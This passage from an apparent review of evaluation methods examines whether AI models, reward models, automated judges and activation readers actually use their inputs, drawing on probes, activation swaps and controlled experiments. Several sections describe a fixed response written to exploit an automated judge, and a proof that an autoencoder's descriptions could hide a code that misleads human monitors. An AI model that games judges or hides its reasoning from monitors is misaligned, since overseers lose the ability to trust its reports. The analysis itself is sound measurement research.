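Training can also help separate the explanations. Dassen and colleagues added a new word meaning "use the picture" to a model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent it. The average FLIP for pictures rose from .367 to .664. Such a small addition can hardly have taught the models to see, so they must already have been able to read many of the details they had failed to report. On the news frames, by contrast, the models had trouble finding the evidence, since enlarging the relevant part of the picture raised FLIP for every model and every training method, in one case from .376 to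 .595.

The objection is a good reason not to say that a model makes no use of the picture when it miscounts a dog's legs. It applies much less to edits that replace one ordinary possibility with another, such as moving a cup from the left of a bowl to the right. A strong expectation doesn't explain failures on those edits, although poor perception of the image may.

### When accuracy survives further training

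A model's use of its input can also change when developers train it on new tasks. Chen, Xiao and Tang (2026), in *Hidden Forgetting in Continual Multimodal Learning*, trained models on eight sets of visual questions in turn, from science questions to scanned documents, and kept retesting them on the earlier sets. They also hid one source of evidence at a time, such as the picture, the text recognised in it or the parts of a chart. If $\ell$ is the model's loss on the correct answer, which is higher when the model finds that answer less likely, the importance of source $m$ and its share of the total are

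$$s_m = \max(0,\ \ell_{\text{without } m} - \ell_{\text{with everything}}), \qquad q_m = \frac{s_m}{\sum_n s_n}.$$

A common way to prevent forgetting is to penalise a model when its answers differ from those of its previous version. In a pilot study, this reduced the average loss of accuracy on old tasks from 2.72% to 1.57%. But in 66.3% of the comparisons, accuracy had fallen by no more than 2% while the sources' shares had shifted substantially. In a later analysis, the most important source had changed for 35.9% of the answers that stayed correct. Chen and colleagues report that the models often relied less on the text, charts and documents and more on easier guesses. When they also penalised changes in the shares, that figure fell to 14.6%.

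Without the penalty on changed answers, only 14.4% of the comparisons in the pilot combined stable accuracy with a large shift. A comparison counts only if accuracy holds up, so a method that preserves accuracy better will have more that qualify. The result therefore doesn't mean that the penalty made evidence use worse.

The shares also measure a change in the mix of evidence, which may not be a decline. If a model came to depend half as much on every source, each $s_m$ would halve and the shares would stay the same. So the pilot's measure would miss a model that had begun to ignore its input altogether. The paper's appendix also contains passages from an unrelated study, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

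Chen and colleagues sensibly propose that a grounded model should react strongly when the relevant evidence disappears, and hardly at all to harmless changes such as slight image noise or a reworded question. A model that reacts strongly to both may just be fragile. Their main measures of hidden forgetting test only the first requirement, and they hide evidence without replacing it. These measures can show that a model's answer depends on a chart, but not that the model would give the new correct answer if a bar in the chart were taller.

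## Evidence from inside the model

When a model says that a five-legged dog has four legs, the answer alone doesn't show whether the model failed to detect the fifth leg or detected it and still gave the usual answer. To find out, some researchers examine the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to answer. A language model treats its input as a sequence of positions, one for each small piece of text or picture. Each position has a long list of numbers, called its *state*, which the model's layers update one after another.

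Three kinds of measurement are common. *Attribution* scores how much each part of the input contributed to the answer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict something, such as the number of legs, from activations. A *causal swap*, also called activation patching, copies activations from one run of the model into another to see whether the answer changes. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) uses causal swaps on pictures such as a blue strawberry, with one prompt that makes the model answer from the picture and another that makes it answer from general knowledge. A component has a flip rate of 0.33 if copying its activation from the run with the first prompt into the run with the second changes the answer from red to blue in 33% of examples.

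### Attribution

*TRACE* measures attribution by silencing half-second pieces of a ten-second recording in various combinations and tracking how much the model's preference for its chosen answer changes. The five models differed widely in accuracy but hardly at all in the share of attribution that fell on the relevant sound. The paper warns against interpreting gaps smaller than about 0.05, so the five are indistinguishable on this measure. They did differ in how often they changed their answer when an edit to the recording changed the correct one. Qwen3-Omni, the most accurate model, did so after 45.9% of these edits, and AF-Next, the least accurate, after 22.8%.

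A model can give weight to the right sound and still misinterpret it. In 67% to 73% of the wrong answers, the relevant sound received more attribution per second than the recording as a whole. This test is lenient, because random scores would also pass it fairly often. But for two of the models, the relevant sound received a larger share of the attribution when the answer was wrong than when it was right.

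Like the shares that Chen and colleagues used to measure hidden forgetting, these shares also don't reveal how much the input mattered in total.

Attention weights, which determine how strongly a layer draws on each position, are no more reliable. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) examined what models do after a false statement appears in their own reasoning. In MiMo-VL-7B, attention to the relevant part of the picture was about equally concentrated whether the model recovered from the false statement (3.81 times as dense as elsewhere) or adopted it (3.93 times). In InternVL3.5-8B, however, the ratio was 3.06 when the model recovered and 1.54 when it adopted the statement.

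### Probes and their baselines

A probe, like a blind competitor, can succeed because something other than the property of interest predicts the label. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) tried to detect from activations whether a model that had received an image was answering as though it had none. They ran Ovis2.5-2B and Qwen3-VL-32B with and without the images. They labelled a response a mirage if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image, and a non-mirage if it said without the image that it couldn't tell.

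To keep the probes from just learning the topic of the question, the researchers reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of wordings that had received different labels for the same image. As a control, they trained a Naive Bayes classifier on only the words in the responses. Each cell below gives the accuracy of a simple linear probe, then that of the Naive Bayes classifier.

| Model and training data | VQA-RAD | MMMU-Pro | MedXpertQA |
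|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis, matched pairs | 75% / 62% | 65% / 58% | 68% / 67% |
| Qwen, matched pairs | 72% / 59% | 58% / 55% | 57% / 45% |
| Ovis, all examples | 68% / 75% | 73% / 81% | 57% / 68% |
| Qwen, all examples | 61% / 77% | 65% / 82% | 63% / 80% |

The probe was always more accurate than the text classifier on matched pairs, though sometimes only slightly. Without matching, the text classifier was always more accurate, so the probe's accuracy there is no evidence of anything beyond word choice.

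Another probe, trained on the difference between the activations with and without the image, reached 98% on VQA-RAD. However, it may largely have been detecting refusals, because the label depends on the model's output without the image and the probe used activations from that same run.

A more basic problem is that a response is labeled a mirage if the model would have given it without the image, even if the model did use the image. The probes therefore predict only how the model behaves when the image is missing. Ben-Levi and colleagues acknowledge that a mirage can't be observed directly when an image is present, and they call their labels a proxy and their main claim correlational. They also hypothesize that some mirages come from a false image that the model constructs internally and others from the text alone.

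Middle layers that favour the same answer for every input can look as if they hold a correct answer that the model fails to output. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) applied the final step of three models to their middle layers to see which answer each layer favoured. In 68% to 91% of the models' errors on POPE, some middle layer favoured the correct answer. This happened in at least 95% of the cases where a model wrongly answered no, but in less than 5% of those where it wrongly answered yes. Middle layers that favour yes for every picture would produce this pattern.

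Zhang also found that swapping states at these layers corrected almost none of the errors, and concluded that the models don't use the information there. The design can't support that conclusion, because each replacement state came from an item with the opposite correct answer. On a yes-or-no question, that is the wrong answer the model was already giving, so even a swap that worked perfectly would not have corrected the error.

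### Answers that survive blurring

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, combined a behavioural test with probes and swaps. They blurred the pictures from twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects were unrecognisable, and looked for answers that stayed the same at every step. Comparing answers for only the sharpest and blurriest pictures would have included those that changed and later changed back. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 49.2% of answers at the last step matched the answers for the sharpest pictures, but only 32.2% had never changed.

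| Model | Answers that never changed | Accuracy, sharp pictures | Accuracy, strongest blur | Accuracy, no picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 32.2% | 65.0% | 37.2% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.7% | 68.1% | 34.1% | 37.8% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 48.1% | 54.7% | 34.8% | 34.2% |

The first column averages over benchmarks, and the others average over all 42,078 questions. The models were about as inaccurate with the strongest blur as with no picture, so the blur must have removed nearly everything useful.

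As the pictures in RePOPE, a corrected version of POPE, were blurred, accuracy on all questions fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of these were correct. This isn't evidence that the model got them right without the help of the picture, because an answer that never changed is the same one the model gave when the picture was sharp. The 93.3% shows only that the model answered these questions about as well as the rest when the pictures were sharp.

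A model might examine sharp pictures carefully but answer no whenever it can't make anything out. If it switches to no as the blur increases and stays there, every no it gave to a sharp picture will stay the same, including those based on careful examination. Zhou and colleagues accept that an unchanged answer can be justified when enough evidence survives the blur. But even when no evidence survives, an unchanged no could be this default, so it doesn't show that the model ignored the evidence in the sharp picture. Their test finds questions for which the benchmark would reward the same answer without the detail, but it can't show whether the model used the detail when it was there.

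### A late jump in one model

For the internal measurements, Zhou and colleagues used 197 pairs of normal and edited pictures from VLMBias, the benchmark that includes pictures with extra legs. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures, and it gave the same answer for the edited version of 131 of those.

They trained a separate probe for each of the model's 36 layers to read a count from the state at the last position of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. The training images were ordinary photographs, so the probes couldn't simply learn which numbers go with edited animals. When the model gave the familiar count, at least one middle-layer probe gave the correct count a probability above 50% in 49.8% of cases, and in 62.5% for the 7B model. This suggests that the models had often detected the extra leg. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because checking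 several layers gives noisy probes more chances to be right by luck.

The researchers then tested whether these states affected the answer of the 3B model:

1. Run the model on the normal picture and on the edited one, with the same question.
2. At one layer, copy the last position's state from the edited run into the normal run.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and measure how far the model's preference has moved from the familiar count towards the edited one.
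4. Repeat for every other layer.

The preference is the log odds between the two counts. Swaps at early and middle layers hardly changed it. The average shift was 0.067 at layer 26, rose to 0.223 at layer 27 and reached 0.301 at the last layer. Almost all of the increase at layer 27 came from that layer's attention step, in which each position collects information from earlier ones.

At the last layer, the copied state completely determines the answer, so 0.301 is the full average effect of editing the picture. An effect of this size multiplies the odds of the edited count relative to the familiar one by $e^{0.301}$, or about 1.35. If the model had assigned the familiar count 100 times the probability of the edited one, the edit would reduce that ratio to about 74. The picture did affect the model's output probabilities, but far too little to change most answers.

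Zhou and colleagues conclude that shifting the answer requires changing the late states. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because they replaced only the state at the last position. After an early swap, the remaining layers could still collect information about the normal picture from the image positions, which might cancel the effect. The jump may mark the layer at which much of the picture's influence reaches the last position. They also ran the swaps on only one model, although the correlation between the probes' readings and the answers became strong in the late layers of all three.

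### Where to swap

Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, show that the effect of replacing a model's internal states depends heavily on which positions are replaced. They gave models pictures of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and replaced some of the states with those from a run on a picture of the same object in its usual colour. Replacing the state at the last position changed the answer from the actual colour to the usual one in 0% to 1% of cases. Replacing the states at every position changed it in 60% to 84%.

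The second result is less informative than it seems, because replacing every state at a layer amounts to giving the model the normal picture. Replacing the states at only some positions is more useful, because it shows which ones were responsible. In most of the nine models tested this way, replacing only the image positions had nearly the same effect as replacing all positions, whereas replacing only the text positions had almost none. An experimenter who replaced only the last position would have wrongly concluded that the picture hardly mattered.

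Probes could also read the actual colour about equally well whether or not the model reported it, so the failures on these pictures probably came from a strong expectation rather than poor perception. The evidence for counting is more mixed, because probes found the correct count in only about half to two thirds of the failures.

### When to swap

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-32B to count the objects of a certain colour in one quarter of a picture. The model reasoned in writing before giving a number. At a chosen point partway through the answer, the researchers replaced the stored states at all the image positions with those from a recoloured picture that had a different correct count. They kept the question and the text written so far the same.

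Replacing the model's states with those from a new picture made it give the new picture's count more often when the swap came before the model had written any of the colours it needed. On the same 79 pictures, a swap made after the model had written enough to determine the count produced no observed increase. Two controls suggest that the early effect was not just disruption. Replacing the states with identical ones changed nothing in any of 59 checks. Recolouring an object outside the relevant quarter, which works like a same-label swap, lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points (95% interval −2.3 to 4.6).

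The model had probably already used the picture to write down the colours before the later swap, and then counted from its own text. Testing only that swap could therefore make it look as if the model ignored the picture. Osaka and colleagues found something similar when the model answered without reasoning first. Blocking its access to the image during the answer had no observed effect, but blocking it while the model processed the question lowered accuracy. They warn that a zero effect doesn't show that image information is absent or unused, because the model may have taken it in earlier or may get it by another route.

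A large effect can also be misleading. In *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026), altering activations along one internal direction strongly affected the answer scores of a model called Janus, but Janus seems to rely on a different pathway when it generates answers.

### Intermediate states that models bypass

Some developers train models to produce extra internal states between receiving a picture and answering. The training makes these states resemble the relevant part of the picture, and developers often treat a close resemblance as a sign of quality. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way. They then had the models answer 191 questions while setting the extra states to zero, adding noise to them or replacing them with states from another question.

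Accuracy changed by at most 4.2 points (eight questions), and the largest change was an improvement. The two versions whose states most resembled their targets were the least accurate, at 57.1%, compared with 69.6% to 71.7% for the other three.

Linear probes identified the correct option 49% to 69% of the time from the state that produces the answer, but only 33% to 42% of the time from the extra states. Always choosing A would score 37%, because A is correct for 71 of the 191 questions. This is higher than the 25% that the paper gives as chance for four options. The probes therefore found little or no information about the answer in the extra states.

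None of this means that the models ignored the picture. They still had its ordinary image states, which the experiment left alone.

### What each measurement can establish

If a probe finds the fifth leg in a model's activations, the model has probably detected it. If the leg has a high attribution score, it influenced the answer. Neither result shows that the model would answer correctly if the number of legs changed. A causal swap is stronger evidence because it replaces an internal state with one from another picture and shows how the answer changes. If the answer changes to the correct one for the other picture, the experiment resembles an opposite-label swap inside the model and needs the same kind of control.

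Causal swaps also require access to a model's internal states, which developers of commercial models don't normally provide. These experiments used only open models with at most 72 billion parameters, so there is no comparable evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

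## Reward models, automated judges and tools that read activations

If a model ignores the X-rays it receives, its score misleads people about that model. A model that ignores its input can also cause errors about other models when it is used to train, grade or inspect them. Developers reinforce the behaviour that a reward model scores highly, leaderboards rank systems by an automated judge's verdicts, and safety researchers look for signs of deception in a tool's descriptions of a model's internal states. These outputs are worthless as evidence about the model being examined if the tool would have produced them whatever input it received.

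### Reward models without the question

A reward model scores responses to a prompt, and developers use the scores to train a language model or to pick the best of several responses. For problems with a definite answer, the score is often an estimate of

$$r(x, y) = P(y \text{ is correct} \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. The instance input therefore has two parts. A reward model that ignored $x$ could judge only how correct a response looks on its own.

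*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models use the question when choosing among solutions to mathematics problems. A small Llama model wrote eight solutions to each problem, a reward model chose one, and the researchers recorded how often the chosen solution was right. They then deleted the question from the reward model's input or replaced it with one from another problem. They tested two reward models, an outcome model trained to judge final answers and a process model trained to judge each step. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of problems.

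| Question shown to the reward model | Outcome model | Process model |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| None | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Another problem's | 24.0% | 23.2% |
| No reward model used | 24.8% | 24.8% |

The reward models still provided 71% and 77% of their usual benefit without the question, but none with the wrong question. The pattern was the same for a stronger Qwen model that wrote 16 solutions per problem. Its reward model raised accuracy from 64.4% to 67.4% with the question and to 67.2% without it. The wrong question removed nearly all of the gain.

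Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is consistent and depend little on understanding the problem. The deletion results seem to support this, but a simpler explanation is that a worked solution usually repeats most of the question. If it says that Tom had 12 apples, gave away 5 and has 6 left, a grader can find the subtraction error without seeing the question. Deleting the question mainly hides a different kind of error, where the solution is sound but solves the wrong problem.

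The substitution results, by contrast, suggest that the reward model uses the question. When it is given another problem's question, all eight solutions are wrong answers to that question, and a perfect grader would give each of them a probability near zero. The grader's ranking would then contain almost no information about which solution solves the original problem, so its choice would be about as good as a random one. We should therefore expect a fall to roughly 24.8% from a reward model that reads the question, whereas one that ignored it would have stayed at 35.2%.

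The deletion and substitution tests together show that these reward models can do without the question but use it when it is present. Neither test shows that they use its details, since a crude comparison of topics would be enough to detect a random question. Xu and colleagues also ran a stricter test that kept the question but replaced its numbers with random ones. This changed the scores more than deletion or substitution did, most clearly on GSM8K, a set of school problems. That is encouraging, but they measured only the size of the change. A correct solution usually becomes wrong when the numbers change, so its score should fall, and the size of the change doesn't show whether it did.

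### Responses under the wrong prompt

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested seven reward models on everyday requests by substituting prompts. Each model scored every response with the prompt it answered and with four random prompts. The original prompt produced the highest score in 88% to 99% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 20% expected by chance.

This could have happened if some prompts got high scores regardless of the response, so the researchers repeated the test with every response replaced by the same polite reply. The original prompt then ranked first 19% to 21% of the time. The reward models' scores must have depended on the match between prompt and response.

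Part of that match is only a shared topic. When the wrong prompt was related but asked for something else, the average score fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations, compared with 1.1 to 3.7 for random prompts. These drops are still large, so most of the models seem to respond to more than a change of topic.

Another experiment shows how a summary statistic can hide a reward model's use of the prompt. Some of the variation in the model's scores lies between prompts, because the responses to one prompt tend to score higher than the responses to another. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one generic instruction, such as "Please respond.", and much of this variation remained. But the correlation between the average score of a prompt's responses and their average human rating fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15, so the remaining differences no longer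 had much to do with quality. A tester who looked only at the size of the variation might conclude that the prompts hardly mattered.

Ordinary reward-model benchmarks can't detect a constant added to every score for one prompt, because they compare only responses to the same prompt. The constant matters to a developer who keeps the highest-scoring 30% of responses from a large dataset, because it can move all of a prompt's responses above or below the cut-off.

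### Automated judges

An automated judge is a language model that grades responses or chooses between them, usually in place of human raters. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses such a judge to compare a system's response to each instruction with a reference model's. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng et al., 2024) showed that a single fixed response, unrelated to any of the instructions, could reach a win rate of 86.5%.

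In most of the earlier examples, a constant prediction scored well because it was often correct. This response was useless for every instruction, so its high score was entirely the judge's error. The result shows that a system can get a high win rate without using its instructions. Because the researchers wrote the response to exploit the judge, the result doesn't show that ordinary systems earned their win rates this way.

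The 86.5% was measured on one benchmark with one judge, a 2023 version of GPT-4, and isn't an estimate for 2026. Much stronger models now do this work. In November 2026, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 rate ordinary responses that humans had also rated on a scale from 0 to 4. The 30% that Sonnet rated highest had an average human rating of 3.23, and Haiku's top 30% averaged 3.26, against 2.83 for a random selection. Current judges' scores are therefore informative about ordinary responses. The study didn't test a response designed to fool the judges, so it is unclear how much of the old weakness remains.

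A judge can also give a constant answer by always preferring the response it sees first. If the tester shows every pair in both orders and averages the results, such a judge gives each system exactly 50%, and the tester may conclude that the systems are equally good. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski met a less extreme version of this problem when they compared two similar models. Two open judges favoured neither model, but one judge chose the same response in both orders for only 22% to 27% of the prompts, and the other for only 8% to 12%. The researchers rightly say that the comparison does not establish that the models differ or that they are equally good.

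### How one model describes another's activations

Activation readers address a different problem. People can't interpret a model's activations directly, so researchers have a second language model describe them in words. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Give the model under study, the *target*, a piece of text and record its activations at a chosen layer.
2. Give the second model, the *reader*, a prompt with a question and a placeholder, such as "What is the name of the city?"
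3. While the reader processes this prompt, insert the recorded activations in place of its own at the placeholder.
4. Let the reader generate text as usual, and treat that text as a description of the target's activations.

Patchscopes inserts the activation from a single position in the target model into a reader model, which needs no training if it is a copy of the target. LIT inserts the activations from every position, and it first trains the reader to answer questions about activations, using examples with known answers.

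The reader's instance input is the target's activations, which are meant to reveal something about the target that its text doesn't. But the reader could recover the original text from the activations and answer correctly from its own knowledge, without learning anything about what the target knows.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six kinds of fact from earlier studies, such as a country's currency and an athlete's sport. The baseline was the same language model, given the text and the question but no activations.

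| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The text-only model matched or beat both methods on average. Patchscopes did worst even though the scoring favoured it, because it produced one output for each layer of the reader and was marked correct if any output contained the answer. These results reflect a limitation of the test. A reader that is a copy of the target knows the same currencies, so a correct answer can't show whether the knowledge came from the reader or the target.

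### Recovering the text from the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether the text alone could explain the readers' scores. They trained a third model to reconstruct a text from the target's activations, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model. Without receiving any activations, the Llama model averaged 0.64 on the six kinds of fact, the same as LIT.

This *inversion* experiment shows that the activations preserve the text well enough for a method that reconstructs it to get the same score as LIT, but it doesn't show that LIT works that way. When the inversion model received the activation from only one position, its reconstructions were worse, and the answers based on them averaged at most about 0.31, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes.

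### When the reader and the target know different facts

A better test gives the target knowledge that the reader lacks. Li and colleagues invented people with details such as a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport, and trained the target on their biographies. When the details fitted the stereotypes that go with each name, LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the details among the people, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original, stereotypical details better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned, which shows that LIT was guessing from the names.

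In a third version, the details themselves were invented, and both methods scored zero on everything. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a reader may be unable to produce an invented word it has never seen, even if the activations encode it. The shuffled version avoids this problem because it used ordinary countries and foods.

Li and colleagues also trained the reader on the invented facts. LIT's six accuracies average 0.24 when the target had been trained on the facts too, and 0.27 when it hadn't. For Patchscopes, the averages are 0.35 and 0.37. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful reader should score zero if the target wasn't trained on the facts. That is too strict, because each kind of detail had at most ten possible values and guessing would often succeed. The comparison between the two conditions is more convincing. Training the target on the facts made no visible difference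 to the readers' accuracy, which is what we would expect if they didn't use what the target had learned.

The experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, and larger readers may do better.

### Natural language autoencoders

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) added a check on the individual activation. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models. The first writes a short description of an activation, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that help the second, so nobody needs to know the right description in advance.

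If $h$ is the activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}.$$

If the first model always wrote the same description, the second could do no better than predict the average activation every time, which is the baseline and scores zero. The autoencoders in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their descriptions must depend on the activation.

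The score doesn't show that a description contains anything beyond the text. Before the main training, the researchers trained both models on summaries of the text the target had read, and this alone typically produced a score of 0.3 to 0.4. They also acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests of the descriptions' content.

A good reconstruction also doesn't mean that the description is true. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to a particular chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad statements about the theme were right more often than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring positions. Deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to be used for checking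 individual claims.

### Measuring and reducing unsupported claims

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) divided descriptions into separate claims and had a language model check each one against the original text. With four autoencoders released by Anthropic, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims.

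These percentages overstate the share of false claims, because a true statement about what the target was planning would count as unsupported if the text didn't mention it. But many of the errors were clearly made up, such as several different false names for one person.

The descriptions still contained information about the particular text. Lek and colleagues paired similar texts with opposite answers, for example one where Alice lent Bob a book and one where Bob lent it to Alice. A judge answered a question about one text using either the description of that text or the description of the other, much like an opposite-label swap. Within a few hundred training steps, the matching description made the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as probable as the other description did, up from about 2 to 3 times at the start.

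Unsupported claims also became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate in their Claude models. Lek and colleagues suggest that the reward is partly responsible, because it favors any wording that helps the reconstruction, true or not.

They also found that the reward gives no credit for some useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half of the possibilities. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the description doesn't improve the best single guess and receives no reward.

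In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the second model receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between up and right, the model can now infer from "horizontal" that the original pointed right. The table shows the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support.

| Target model | Anthropic's release | Standard method, rerun | Flow-NLA |
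|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The judge's accuracy on questions about the text stayed within one point of the standard method's. Despite the improvement, most claims were still unsupported.

### What a person can learn from the descriptions

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders through the Lens of Emergent Communication*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a human reader will learn the truth. Suppose the first model swapped the words "French" and "German" in its descriptions, and the second model swapped them back. The reconstructions would be as good as before, but the descriptions would mislead a human reader.

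The proof shows only what is possible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a hidden code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstructions. But Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner in which one autoencoder began its training with implausible descriptions. Its reconstruction score was 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a normal autoencoder, but a judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal one.

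Denamganaï therefore directly measured what a judge could learn from the autoencoder's descriptions. For each conversation, a language model wrote a true account and up to eight false ones that changed one or two details. A second language model, the judge, read the description and picked an account. Its score was the share of false accounts that the true one beat, with ties counting half. Denamganaï also gave the judge the description of a different conversation, to check whether the judge could spot the true account from its wording alone.

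For Qwen2.5-7B, the judge scored 0.615 with the right description and 0.563 with the wrong one. The right description therefore closed

$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

of the gap between the wrong description's score and a perfect one. For Gemma-3-12B it closed about 25%. The conversation itself closed 92% to 100%. Yet the judge was good at telling which conversation a description came from. The descriptions mostly conveyed the subject and lost the details.

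Anyone who has the conversation can check such details without an activation reader. A more important test is whether the descriptions reveal something the text can't. Denamganaï gave the two models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, and in others the model gave the hinted answer even without the hint. Only a run without the hint could distinguish the two cases.

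A linear probe on Gemma's activations partly distinguished the two cases, with an area under the curve of 0.87 on one set of questions and 0.76 on the other. For Qwen, the values were 0.73 and 0.72. But none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint, and reading them closed at most 8% of the gap. The activations contained information about the model's processing that the descriptions left out, at least at the single position the experiment examined.

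### The case for using activation readers anyway

The defenders of these tools don't claim that every sentence in the descriptions is reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and testing the resulting ideas by other means. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions kept referring to Russian long before the model answered, which led the researchers to suspect a fault in its training data. They found prompts that had been translated into English while the responses were left in the original language. Because the researchers checked the data, a wrong suggestion from the descriptions would have wasted time but not led to a false conclusion.

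One experiment also provides good causal evidence that the descriptions can capture something the model uses, though it doesn't show how often they do. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while the system prompt rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers took a description of its activations, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the second half of the autoencoder to turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activations produced more odd numbers than adding a change in a random direction. The edit contained no mention of odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by making a word more likely.

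Karvonen, Chua and colleagues give the best reply to Li and colleagues in *Activation Oracles* (2025). They trained readers on a wider range of questions about activations, including what text came before or after. These readers could recover facts that a target model had learned in fine-tuning and that were not in its input, even though the readers had never trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The readers in the tests with invented people mostly failed to do this, so that failure may be specific to particular readers rather than a limit of the whole approach.

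Denamganaï got weaker results with one such oracle. Its descriptions closed 19% of the gap on the accounts of conversations and at most 5% in the hint experiment. But Denamganaï gave it only the prompt "Describe this text.", which was not among its training questions, and never asked it whether the hint had changed the answer. The oracle also read a layer it had not been trained on.

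## How to design and analyse a test of input use

Many of the experiments described so far left a doubt that one more cheap control would have removed. Zafar and colleagues, for example, drew random replacement images without checking whether the correct answer had changed. An evaluator can avoid most such problems by planning the whole test before running any of it:

1. Write down the evidence that should decide each answer, and how the answer should change if that evidence changes.
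2. Estimate blind accuracy, both by training a competitor on the questions alone and by removing the input from the model under test.
3. Give the model identical inputs at least twice and count how many answers change.
4. Alter every item's input in two ways, once so that the correct answer stays the same and once so that it changes.
5. Score the two altered versions of each item together.
6. Report the result beside accuracy, for the whole test and for each kind of question and case.

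*CrossProjection* comes close to this design. Some of its questions mark an object on one drawing of a building and ask which candidate on a second drawing is the same object, so the mark should decide the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol got 21 of 25 questions about real drawings right, but only seven when the first drawing was blanked out. Guessing among four candidates would give about the same score as that, so the model uses the first drawing.

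A separate test moved the mark to another object, which changed the correct candidate. The test also recoloured or reordered the candidates, which should not affect the choice. Sol was right for both positions of the mark in only 38 of 96 attempts. In one building with two nearly mirrored bedrooms, it chose the same bedroom all 12 times, wherever the mark was.

### The noise floor

The experimenters ran this test twice with identical inputs. Terra scored 46 out of 96 both times, but ten of its answers changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, which together make up 21% of its answers. The share of answers that change between identical runs is the *noise floor*. Terra's is at least 21%, because that figure leaves out any switches from one wrong candidate to another.

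If the experimenters had swapped the drawings between the two runs, they would have recorded a change rate of at least 21% even if the swap had no effect on Terra's answers. This does not show up in the overall score, because the gains and losses cancel.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a similar retest. Opus 5 rejected nine of 18 flawed problems in the first run and eight in the second, but gave the same verdict both times on only 11.

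Evaluators can lower the noise floor by making the model always choose its most probable next word. Lotfinia and colleagues did this in the chest X-ray audit, where 88 combinations of X-ray and finding happened to occur more than once. Mistral-Small-4-119B never changed its answer to a repeated input, but it changed 13.6% of its correct answers when given a new X-ray with the same label. Most of those changes were therefore probably reactions to something in the images other than the finding.

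A model can remain sensitive to trivial differences in its input even without random sampling. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with random sampling turned off. They reworded each question in several ways, checked that the meaning was the same, and compared each model's original result with its most common result across the wordings.

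Accuracy usually changed by less than five points. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on a set of mathematics problems by both measures, yet its result switched between right and wrong on 9.7% of them. Among the cases where accuracy stayed the same, the largest share of questions with a changed result was 23.1%, for a small Qwen model on factual questions, although some of those changes were between a wrong answer and no attempt. The evidence was the same, so none of these changes can be a correct response to new evidence.

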